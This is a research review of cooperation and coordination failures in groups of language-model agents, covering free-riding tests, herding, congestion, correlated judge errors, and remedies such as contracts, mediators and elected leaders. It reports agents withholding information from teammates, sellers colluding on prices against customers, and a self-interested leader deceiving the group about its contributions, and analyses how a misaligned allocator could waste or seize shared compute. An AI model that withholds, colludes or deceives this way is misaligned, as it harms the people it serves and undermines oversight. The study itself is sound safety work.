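An agent that adds little to a group's result isn't always free-riding. It may be unable to help, it may repeat others' work, or the group may do better when it holds back. These cases differ in how well the agent works alone, how hard it works in the group and whether the group would gain if the agent did more.

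| Explanation | Can do the work alone | Effort in the group | Would the group gain if it did more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Yes | Low | Yes |
| Inability | No | Low or high | No |
| Duplicated work | Yes | High | No, unless it does something different |
| Sensible division of labour | Yes or no | Low, or limited to its own part | No |

*Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (2024) defines social loafing, a concept from research on human teams, as contributing less in a group than one would alone. People sometimes do the opposite, working harder because they expect their teammates to do badly. A strong agent with a heavy workload may therefore be compensating for weak teammates that are contributing as much as they can.

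*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) automated one side of an exchange to separate unwillingness to cooperate from inability. Ten agents running on the same model needed information from one another to complete tasks. They were told to maximize the group's revenue, and both asking and sending were free. In one version, a program made all the requests, so the agents mainly had to send what others asked for. In another, a program sent everything the agents requested, so they only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. Scores are percentages of what perfect play achieved.

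| Model | Ordinary run | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information well but did the rest of the task badly. By contrast, o3 shared poorly but performed nearly perfectly once it no longer had to rely on other agents to send information. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and o3-mini held information back. The evidence is weaker for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in the ordinary runs and may instead have struggled with the large number of automated requests. Agents gave up nothing by sending information, so withholding it wasn't free-riding in the strict sense, but the same method would work if helping required them to give something up.

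Removing an agent and rerunning the team, as Lu and colleagues did, can also show that the agent adds nothing or even does harm. *Compositional RL* (2026) counts a model as harmful if the system does better without it. But removing an idle agent would make as little difference as removing one that works hard but repeats others' work, so the tester also needs a record of what each agent did.

Duplication can be severe. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* estimates how many independent agents a group is worth with

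effective number of agents = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how closely the agents' answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. Ten agents with ρ = 0.5 are worth only 1.8. In debates among 30 copies of a small Qwen model, the variety of answers matched that of about 1.8 independent agents on hard arithmetic and 1.2 on multiple-choice questions. An observer who saw 29 agents add almost nothing might accuse them of loafing, though all 30 had done the work.

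### Teams with strong and weak agents

Very few experiments test Olson's argument directly. A direct test would require agents of different capability that benefit separately from a shared good, each using its own resources to do its work. The tester would measure how much the weak agents produce with a strong teammate, then replace that teammate with another weak agent. If the weak agents then produced more, and the group had needed their help even with the strong teammate, they had been free-riding.

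Each existing study lacks something needed to test Olson's argument. In most of the games above, every agent ran on the same model. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) includes a two-player public-goods game, but it examines how similar the models were, not which was stronger. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) paired strong and weak models on a maze that neither could solve alone. The pairs fell short of what the strong model achieved, even though the strong model could reject bad moves. Together, o3 and GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 Mini did. Olson's argument didn't apply because the strong agent couldn't take over the work.

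*Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026) studied teams in which the strong agent could take over. The agents revised their own instructions and notes after each batch of tasks. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, a weak agent led the team at first and a strong one searched the web. Under one set of rules, the top scorer led the next batch, and the strong agent took the lead.

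After that, the average number of agents active on a task fell from 2.8 to 1.4, and the team's accuracy rose from 48% to 74%. The same strong model scored only 49% when it learned alone. The teammates that dropped out weren't free-riding, because the team did better without their help. The strong agent ended up with both the work and the authority, but it had the authority only because the designers' rules gave it to the top scorer.

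The weak agents were useful on code-heavy tasks, where they did the reading for a strong developer. Before any learning, the team scored 80.5% on these tasks, compared with 73.1% for the strong model alone. On questions about documents, the rule of choosing leaders by score put a weak agent in charge, and the team scored 15%, compared with 21.5% for a team that had learned without this rule. Hwang and colleagues ran the learning process only once per condition, so these differences could partly be luck. Having fewer active agents may also have helped simply by reducing the load on the shared computers.

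## Checking for failures that arise when agents act alike

When agents duplicate one another's work, the only harm is wasted effort. But when they compete for limited space, acting alike can make them all fail, even if none of them is selfish or in charge.

### Matching and congestion

In a matching game, agents do well by choosing the same option. For example, two agents that exchange files both gain from using the same format, and it hardly matters which. In a congestion game, an option gets worse as more agents choose it, so agents do well by spreading out. Ten agents that each need a free server should try ten different servers.

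*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models handle both problems. The study asked 301 people and 16 models to name something, such as any city in the world. Some could earn a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, some for giving a different answer, and some had no reason to do either. Each model's partner was a copy of itself.

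| What earned the reward | Two people gave the same answer | Two copies of a model gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Matching the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differing from the partner | 4% | 27% |

The models adjusted in the right direction, but when they needed to differ, they still gave the same answer nearly seven times as often as people did. The rate of matching answers ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. Many models reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but two copies reasoning this way may well pick the same obscure city. Pairing different models lowered agreement in all three versions, which helped when the partners needed to differ and hurt when they needed to match.

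### A service with 60 places

Suppose 100 agents each decide every day whether to use a service that works well for up to 60 users but becomes too slow to help anyone if more turn up. Economists call this the El Farol bar problem, after a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded.

If every agent follows the rule "go if there was room yesterday", all 100 go after a quiet day and none of them gets any use out of the service. The next day they all stay away, so average attendance is 50, which looks safe even though the service never helps anyone. A cleverer forecast fails in the same way if it leads every agent to the same decision, because when they all expect a crowd, they all stay away and no crowd forms.

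If each agent goes with probability 0.6, independently of the others, average attendance is 60, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. This is much better, but the service is still too crowded on 46% of days because an average of 60 leaves no margin. Lowering the probability to 0.5 makes crowding less common.

| How agents decide | Attendance | Days with more than 60 | Average number helped per day |
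|---|---|---|---|
| Go if there was room yesterday | 100 and 0 in turn | 50% | 0 |
| Go with probability 0.6 | About 60 | 46% | 30 |
| Go with probability 0.5 | About 50 | 2% | 49 |
| A schedule names 60 agents each day | 60 | 0% | 60 |

The failure comes from agents making the same decision at the same time. Sharing a rule does not cause it by itself, because the agents that choose at random also share one. The failure also depends on how overcrowding affects the service. If the service turned away the extra 40 agents, it would still help 60 when all 100 turned up.

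### How one sentence can cause a traffic jam

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on it, so an even split took everyone 60 minutes. When a message named the road that had been less crowded in the previous round, the agents spread out fairly well and averaged 64 minutes.

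The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the message and switch. About 96% of the agents ended up on the same road, and the average journey time rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. A selfish agent that understood this would have switched, so selfishness doesn't explain the jam.

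Groups of 20 people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split. Some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, whereas nearly all the agents avoided it.

The jam also depended on the model. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but they didn't settle on one road. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes.

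A second experiment by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), shows more directly that the problem is similarity within a group. Nine agents each had one last chance to complete a job. One server could take six jobs and another two. All nine agents saw correct evidence that the larger server was working again after a failure. With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose the larger server, so about six jobs were completed and the smaller server stood idle. If each agent had chosen the larger server with probability 0.74, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

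The researchers then showed each agent a random number without saying what it was for. Groups of nine GPT-6.1 Sol agents completed 7.25 jobs on average when the agents saw different numbers, and 5.12 when all nine saw the same number. Both versions used the same set of numbers equally often, so they differed only in whether agents in the same group saw the same number. The share of agents that chose the larger server was almost identical, at 73% and 74%. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing the larger server whatever number it saw.

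### Collisions, floods and fixed prices

Anthropic found similar behaviour in more open-ended tasks. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop", even though separate branches need different names. In a fiction workshop, several agents in several runs independently called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

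The consequences were worse when agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000. Such a program might work well if only one agent ran it, but it is useless when every agent does. This was partly a collective action problem, since an agent that slowed down alone would probably have lost its chance to the others.

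In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Similarity explains why they all made the same move, but not why that move was defection, since identical agents could just as easily have all cooperated.

Acting alike can also benefit the agents at someone else's expense. In Anthropic's pricing game, the three to eight sellers had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximize its own profit. In textbook competition, they would undercut one another until almost no profit was left. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and they matched prices even without one, as described earlier. Customers would face something close to a monopoly, although no seller controlled the others.

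Any seller can copy a price it can see, so matching prices don't prove that similarity led the sellers to collude. In Vending-Bench Arena, where the sellers ran on different models, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a price agreement by one cent. One case proves little, but running Anthropic's market with one model and then with several would show whether a mix of models lowers prices.

### When more intelligence makes things worse

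Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports that more intelligent agents can be worse at avoiding these failures when a shared resource has few places. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that had room for between one and six of them. The simplest agents decided by tossing weighted coins. More sophisticated ones used language models to forecast demand, and some of these also learned from experience or formed groups.

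When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, the coin-tossers overloaded it least often. When it had room for more than about half, the agents that combined different models with learning did best and almost never overloaded it. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

The paper's title is broader than its evidence. All the models were tiny and old, with at most 410 million parameters, so "intelligence" means added forecasting, learning and group formation. The agents that chose at random were also hard to beat, because Johnson set their chance of entering to match the share of places available. When places were scarce, identical agents that learned had the worst results, since all seven could end up making the same choice.

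Johnson also describes a form of "tribal dominance". In the version with groups, when the resource had only one place, some agents won 84% of rounds while the resource was overloaded in about 92%. Agents also won by staying out of an overloaded round, so most of these wins must have come that way. These agents benefited from the overloads without controlling the other agents.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested much larger models in groups of four that competed for two places. With models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than two agents tried to take a place in 72.5% of rounds. This overload rate was 53.8% for smaller models and 31.25% for coin tosses. But the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities the researchers gave the agents. In a version with three agents and one place, the overload rate ranged from 25% for cautious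 agents to 89% for optimistic ones. The gap between larger and smaller models may therefore have little to do with capability.

### When early choices start a stampede

Agents that choose one after another can also fail by copying earlier choices. A small early lead can then grow into a cascade, in which each new choice looks like more evidence for the same option.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* tested this with the 48 songs mentioned earlier. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. The experiment used 13 models, and all agents in a population used the same model. For each model, one population of 1,440 agents chose without seeing how many recommendations each song already had, while 16 populations of 720 agents each could see these counts. Half of these 16 populations saw the songs in random order, and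 the other half saw the most popular songs first.

When agents could see the counts, every model's choices diverged from those it made independently. With the songs in random order, the average divergence was about nine times that of people in a similar 2006 experiment, and with the most popular songs first, it was about four times. When the most popular songs came first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models. Those 30 agents ran on the same model as the others, so their large influence came from choosing early.

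People also corrected themselves more than the language models did. In 15 of the 16 human groups, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in the second half of the experiment. For the language models, the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first.

The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to the songs and chose how many to try, while the agents only read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs came first. Current models may therefore herd less on simple choices like these, but the more capable models tested did not reliably correct a bad start.

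### Control through a shared model

These results show that tests for control can miss the influence of a shared model. Suppose 100 agents run on one model and decide by majority vote, and all of them favour the same option. Changing one agent's opening position would not change the decision, so a tester would correctly conclude that no agent is in charge. But replacing the model behind all 100 could reverse the decision.

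When agents share a model, whoever shapes how that model behaves may be able to change what the whole network does. That could be the developer that trains the model, the company that writes the agents' shared instructions, or the author of a message they all read. This differs from control by a dominant agent because the agents already agree, so none of them imposes anything on the others.

The road experiment shows how large this influence can be. In round 31 of some runs, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the recommendation and warning with the previous round's travel times. Between 86% and 98% of the agents immediately changed roads, a far larger effect than any single driver had.

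| What the tester changes | Whose influence it measures |
|---|---|
| One agent's opening position | That agent's |
| The instructions or news that all agents receive | Whoever writes them |
| The model behind all the agents | The developer's |

This kind of influence isn't always deliberate. Anthropic presumably didn't intend for 18 agents to choose the same branch name. A developer who wanted to control a network through its model would have to predict how a change in training would affect the group. That may be difficult, given that a warning about crowding caused a traffic jam.

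Limited agents are also less likely to keep one another in check if they all run on the same model. If the model has a blind spot or a dangerous tendency, the copies that review the work may have it too.

### Counting models and comparing mistakes

A simple first check is to list the model each agent runs on, since agents with different names and owners may share one. The formula for the effective number of controllers can also be applied to models. If 70 of 100 agents run on one model, 20 on another and 10 on a third, the effective number of models is 1/(0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 1.9.

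Different models can still make the same mistakes, so the next step is to compare their errors on questions with known answers. Suppose two agents each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 4 questions. If they are both wrong on 12, the correlation is

(0.12 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

The tester can estimate how many independent agents the group is equivalent to by putting the average correlation across all pairs into the formula from the discussion of duplicated work.

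*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to no more than 2.6. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the errors had been independent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

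Some questions are hard for everyone, which would make even unrelated agents fail together. Kohli controlled for this by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them, but the grouping explained only 7% of the gap in accuracy.

Choosing models from different developers helped very little. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check product labels, found a larger gap, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Even so, the 21 judges provided only as much information as about 2.6 independent judges.

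The best models may even be the most redundant. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. Replacing some of the six most accurate judges with judges ranked 15th to 32nd made the panel more accurate and more diverse. A network of only the strongest models could therefore have fewer independent checks than a mixed one.

These figures come from judging tasks, so they may not apply to agents that trade or write code. It is better to measure the correlation on the network's own decisions. When a decision has no correct answer, the tester can instead measure how often two agents choose the same option, as Ballestero and colleagues did.

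### Would real agents be more varied?

Agents may act less alike in deployment than in these experiments, because they have different owners, instructions and memories, and many run on different models. Anthropic also expects deployed agents to vary more than the agents in its experiments, though still less than people in the same situation.

There is some evidence that agents built on the same model can come to act differently. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 GPT-4o agents around a simulated bar that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. The agents started with no memories and differed only in name and position. They developed different memories as they moved around and talked, and some never went in. In one run, an agent left voluntarily to make room for others. Attendance usually settled slightly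 above the comfortable level, a much milder failure than all 20 crowding in.

But different backgrounds don't always lead to different choices. The drivers in the road experiment had their own travel histories and differed slightly in how much they cared about time, yet nearly all of them chose the same road. The agents that herded on songs had different invented identities and musical tastes. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, even pairs of different models gave the same answer more often than people did.

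Differences between agents help only if they lead the agents to decide differently. Two shopping agents with very different owners may buy different things all year, then both try to cancel their orders in the same second after reading the same news. Differences between owners are likely to keep agents from acting alike at the same time in many everyday cases, but they help less when one event gives every agent the same reason to act.

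A tester could take the real instructions and memories of a sample of deployed agents, show all the agents the same sudden event, such as a price crash or a server failure, and count how many respond in the same way. Repeating the test with every agent on the same model, and then with a mix of models, would show how much of the similarity comes from the model and how much from the event.

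## Solving collective problems with and without a dominant agent

Preventing free-riding, overuse and crowding seems to require an agent that can make the others cooperate. If this were the only way, a designer would have to choose between a network that functions well and one that no agent controls.

### The case for a dominant agent

Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument for a dominant agent in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people with no common authority to fear can't rely on one another's promises, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words", so even peaceful people have a reason to strike first. His solution was for each person to give a sovereign their right to govern themselves, on condition that everyone else does the same.

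Hobbes thought people were so nearly equal that the weakest could kill the strongest. The sovereign's power comes from the others' obedience, so the sovereign doesn't have to be the strongest or cleverest person. His argument therefore supports concentrating authority, but not necessarily in the most capable agent. Its weak point is that the sovereign promises the subjects nothing, and they have no lawful way to remove a bad one.

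Hegemonic stability theory makes a similar argument about countries, which have no government above them. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in the 1970s that a stable world economy is a public good, and that countries provide too little of it unless one dominant country takes on the job. The usual examples are Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States in the mid-twentieth. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, explains that large actors have more reason than small ones to provide such goods and to organize others to do so. He also notes that researchers were beginning to question whether nineteenth-century Britain had been hegemonic in a meaningful sense.

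In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) distinguishes a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one. A benevolent hegemon provides the collective good itself and tolerates free-riders, as the capable agent did when it maintained the file of checked facts. Only a coercive hegemon controls the others, because it makes them contribute.

### What groups can do without one

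Snidal objects that both versions assume countries can't act together. If a small group can, the decline of the dominant country may lead to a better outcome overall and a fairer division of the gains.

Suppose, for example, that three agents use a monitoring service that costs 10 to run. It is worth 12 to A and 6 each to B and C, so A pays for it alone, and the three gain 2, 6 and 6. A better version costs 18 and is worth 18 to A and 9 each to B and C, so A would gain nothing by buying it alone. Now suppose A loses its lead, so that the basic service is worth 8 to each agent and the better one 12. No agent will pay for either version alone, but if they split the cost of the better one equally, each gains 6. A then gains more than it did when it was dominant, and B and C gain the same as before.

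The agreement could still fail, because any two of them could afford the basic service without the third, so each has a reason to hold out. But in a group of three, everyone can see who is holding out.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many real communities that had solved such problems. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies of shared resources and analysed those with enough detail. Of 44 groups of fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where. Of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 performed well, a larger share than among those run by governments.

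The successful rules varied so much that Ostrom gave up looking for the best ones. She looked instead for features that long-lasting systems shared:

- clear limits on who may use the resource and what it includes
- rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits
- a say for most users in changing the rules
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated violations
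- quick, cheap ways to settle disputes
- a government that recognizes the users' right to make rules
- several layers of organization where the resource is part of a larger system

A later review of over 100 studies found that about two-thirds supported these principles. But where users didn't know one another and couldn't communicate effectively, they overused the resource much as pessimistic theories predict. The agents that drained the shared energy reserve couldn't communicate either.

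Limiting who counts as a user may be the hardest of these principles to apply to AI agents. One owner can start 100 copies of an agent, and if the group gives each copy a vote, that owner gets 100 votes. Hyland and colleagues list such attacks and collusion among the risks of institutions for agents.

Ostrom's communities also had governments above them, just as a network of agents runs on machines that somebody administers. A network can therefore have an authority without having a dominant agent. People could hold that authority, or a simple program could apply fixed rules.

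### Repeated play and reputation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies that need no leader. Six models played one another and copies of themselves in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game, with instructions to maximize their own points. Without a remedy, five of the models defected nearly every time, while GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

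In the table below, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The third column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to models that earned more.

| Remedy | Average payoff | Average after users switch | Lowest-earning model | Highest-earning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | GPT-4o, −13% | GPT-5.2, 14% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% | GPT-4o, 50% | Gemini 3 Flash, 65% |
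| Reputation, partner's record | 32% | Not measured | Gemini 3 Flash, 20% | Qwen3-30B, 40% |
| Reputation, longer record | 23% | Not measured | Gemini 3 Flash, 9% | Qwen3-30B, 32% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% | GPT-4o, 24% | Gemini 3 Flash, 87% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% | GPT-4o, 45% | Gemini 3 Flash, 114% |

Repeated play can sustain cooperation because agents can punish a defector in later rounds. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets nothing. After every round there is an 80% chance of another. If both agents cooperate until someone defects, and defect from then on, each can expect 10 points. An agent that defects in the first round gets 3 points and can expect only 4 more. Cooperating earns an agent at least as many points as defecting when the chance of another round is at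 least 50%.

The threat to stop cooperating gives no agent special power, since each can use it against the other, and the models' payoffs were closer together than under contracts or a mediator. But if two agents both expect defection, they can keep defecting. In a large group, an agent that stops cooperating to punish one defector also hurts everyone else. Ostrom found no community that relied on the threat to stop cooperating forever.

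Reputation is meant to extend cooperation to strangers. Each agent met a new partner every round and could see what that partner had done in its last three rounds. The results were much worse than with repeated play. They were worse still when agents could also see the records of their partners' past partners, although this should have helped them tell a selfish defection from one that punished a defector. Agents even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

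All the agents in the experiment saw the same kind of record and judged it for themselves. In a real network, whoever keeps the records or turns them into a score could gain a lot of influence by deciding which agents the others trust.

### Peer punishment

In peer punishment, an agent gives up some of its own payoff to reduce a rule-breaker's payoff by more. Gupta and colleagues tested this on a shared resource, first with simple programmed agents. When they turned punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation quickly collapsed. They didn't repeat that test with language models.

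Punishment creates its own free-riding problem, because the punisher bears the burden while everyone benefits. Suppose each member of a group gains 3 points when cooperation is restored, and the agent that punishes a defector loses 1 point if it is the most capable and 5 if it is not. Only the most capable agent will do it. As in Olson's argument, that agent ends up doing the work, but this work also gives it power, because it can choose whom to punish. Monitors that answer to the group and penalties that start small would limit that power.

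The language-model agents in the same study could also agree on rules without a leader. Each proposed a rule in ordinary language, and the group voted. Groups that could only vote lasted an average of 27 out of a possible 50 rounds, compared with 18 for groups that could only learn from more successful members and 16 for groups that could do neither. Voting didn't help every model. GPT-4o groups that could only vote lasted 17 rounds, while those on the other two models averaged 32.

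### Contracts and mediators

A contract changes the payoffs. If it requires a defector to give a cooperating partner 2 points, the defector in a prisoner's dilemma ends up with 1 point instead of 3, and its partner gets 2 instead of 0. Each agent then does better by cooperating, no matter what the other does.

In the *CoopEval* experiments, the agents proposed contracts, voted on them and decided whether to accept the winning contract. The game enforced the payments automatically. In Vending-Bench Arena, nobody enforced the price agreement that GPT-5.6 Sol broke by one cent. A contract therefore gives power to whoever enforces it, and some to whoever writes its terms.

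Contracts led to the most cooperation on average, but the gains were very uneven. The version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114%, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 56%, though with a wide margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues note that Claude was sometimes too generous. Contracts may also be too complicated for weaker models, since they were the only remedy that failed to help GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in a game where cooperating is best if the partner also cooperates.

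A mediator chooses for any agent that delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse for an agent than making its own choice, and it is better when the other agent also delegates.

The mediator in the experiment resembled Hobbes's sovereign but had much less power. The agents wrote and chose its plan, saw it in advance and could refuse to delegate. If a mediator could change its plan in secret, or if agents would lose a lot by refusing, it could control the agents that depended on it. Weaker models also struggled to use the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable", and it earned only 24%.

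When users could switch models, cooperation rose to nearly 100% under repeated play, mediators and contracts. This is encouraging because in earlier simulations by Willis and colleagues, selfish agents spread when users copied high earners. But switching can also reduce the variety of models. In one public-goods population with contracts, three of the six lost out to the others. A network could solve its free-riding problem without a dominant agent and still give a few developers more influence over it.

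### Elected and fixed leaders

In theory, a leader that can only talk or move first can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is still the best choice for each of the others. In practice, talk often helps. People in Ostrom's laboratory experiments overused a shared resource less when they could communicate, even though their promises weren't binding.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* tested leaders that had no power to punish. Groups of 8 or 20 agents fished a shared lake for up to six cycles. In the groups with elections, four candidates proposed policies each cycle and the other agents voted. Each agent then decided privately how much to catch. Only the leader saw everyone's true catch, and it reported on this to the group. Other groups had the same leader throughout or no leader. Under the "deceptive" prompt, agents could lie or leave things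 out.

Each cell below gives the results for elected leaders, fixed leaders and no leader, in that order. A higher equality score means the agents' catches were more equal.

| Model, group size and prompt | Total catch | Runs that survived | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8, truthful | 179 / 167 / 118 | 63% / 53% / 0% | 0.79 / 0.85 / 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 8, deceptive | 168 / 153 / 118 | 57% / 42% / 0% | 0.75 / 0.83 / 0.72 |
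| GPT-4.1, 8, truthful | 178 / 151 / 153 | 80% / 57% / 30% | 0.67 / 0.85 / 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, deceptive | 133 / 122 / 127 | 43% / 50% / 30% | 0.63 / 0.84 / 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, truthful | 161 / 131 / 100 | 90% / 47% / 0% | 0.70 / 0.85 / 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, deceptive | 134 / 118 / 100 | 40% / 28% / 0% | 0.65 / 0.80 / 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, truthful | 213 / 190 / 114 | 93% / 72% / 90% | 0.86 / 0.90 / 0.65 |
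| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, deceptive | 206 / 166 / 129 | 93% / 53% / 80% | 0.90 / 0.85 / 0.70 |

The paper reports that electing a leader raised the total catch by 55% and survival time by 129% compared with having no leader. A plain average of its eight sets of results gives gains of 43% and 58%, which are still large.

Elections did better than fixed leaders because the fixed-leader figures average four personalities, including a "competitive" one under which the lake nearly always collapsed in the first cycle. A fixed "prosocial" leader, one that valued the group's catch as well as its own, did better than elections in seven of the eight comparisons, though in one of them by less than a point. Competitive candidates often received no votes, so elections seem to have helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out. This is useful when nobody can tell in advance which agent will lead well, and it addresses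 the weak point in Hobbes's argument.

Leaders sometimes helped even when overfishing wasn't the main problem. Most Gemini groups without a leader avoided depleting the lake's fish, but they caught only 54% to 63% as much as groups with elected leaders. The leaderless groups seem to have been too cautious, while leaders may have helped the other groups agree on how much they could safely catch.

Equality was usually lower with elected leaders than with fixed ones. The groups with elections contained four candidates with different personalities, and a competitive candidate could keep taking large catches after losing. This difference in membership could also have affected the other results.

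The leader's main powers were to propose a policy and to report the catches. With eight GPT-4.1 agents, elections clearly improved results under the truthful prompt but barely improved them under the deceptive one. A group that relies on its leader for information therefore needs a way to check that information, even if it can vote the leader out.

Leaders helped much less in another experiment. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had five agents maintain a settlement on Mars while each pursued its own goals. Without a leader, the settlement survived in 81% of games when the agents could hold meetings and 71% when they couldn't. With a leader that everyone knew about, it survived in about 83%. When only the leader knew of its role, or only the others did, the settlement survived in about 67%.

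Groups with self-interested leaders survived more often than groups with altruistic ones. One self-interested leader told the others that the settlement's health came first, then privately planned to contribute very little. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that altruistic agents were already giving nearly all they could, so making one of them leader added little. A self-interested leader could get others to contribute more while pursuing its own goals, which also shifted the burden onto them.

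In these leadership experiments, all the agents in a group ran on the same model, so neither study shows whether the most capable agent should lead. The models are also old.

### Choosing how to share a compute pool

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Ten agents share a pool that provides 100 hours of computing a day, and they request twice that. Half of the hours they want would produce work worth £3 an hour and the other half £1, so the best possible day yields £300. The designer is considering three arrangements:

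- **Single allocator.** The most capable agent reads every request and decides. It gives 95 hours to the £3 jobs.
- **Rotating allocators.** Five agents take turns, one day each. They are less capable and have to catch up on the queue, so they give 85 hours to the £3 jobs.
- **Priced queue.** Each agent gets the same number of credits each day, and a simple program sells hours to the highest bidders. The agents know what their own jobs are worth, but some with several good jobs run out of credits. The £3 jobs get 90 hours.

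An agent is misaligned if it pursues goals that the people responsible for it didn't intend. Here, a misaligned agent wastes every hour it controls.

| | Single allocator | Rotating allocators | Priced queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a normal day's work | £290 | £270 | £280 |
| Effective number of controllers over five days | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Hours one misaligned agent can waste in five days | 500 | 100 | 50 |

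The last row, which appears to favour the queue, doesn't account for how many agents could be misaligned. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of being misaligned. The single allocator has a 1% chance of wasting the whole pool, so its average loss is 1%. The queue has ten agents that could each waste a tenth of the pool, so its average loss is also 1%. If the designer cares only about the average amount of work done, the single allocator is still the best choice.

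Spreading control mainly reduces the chance of losing everything at once. If the five rotating allocators fail independently, the chance that all of them are misaligned is one in ten billion. If they run on the same model and the fault is in that model, the chance is one in a hundred, the same as for a single allocator. Rotating control among copies of one agent may therefore provide very little protection.

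The queue costs £10 a day compared with the single allocator, about 3% of the output. That is worth paying if losing the whole pool would be far more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it, for example if a hospital depended on the pool or an agent could use it to take over other systems.

The queue also needs protection, because an agent that can save or buy credits could eventually buy the whole pool, and an owner that registers five agents gets five budgets. The designer could make credits expire each day and issue them per owner. A person should control the program and the supply of credits, since an agent that could change either would have the same power as a single allocator.

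Some decisions need more judgement than a queue can provide. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving orchestrators narrow mandates, having several orchestrators check one another, publishing the rules for assigning tasks, and referring decisions to people when safety is at stake. The designer could also keep the single allocator but have a separate program limit each owner to 20 hours a day. A misaligned allocator could still waste hours on poor jobs but could no longer take the whole pool for itself.

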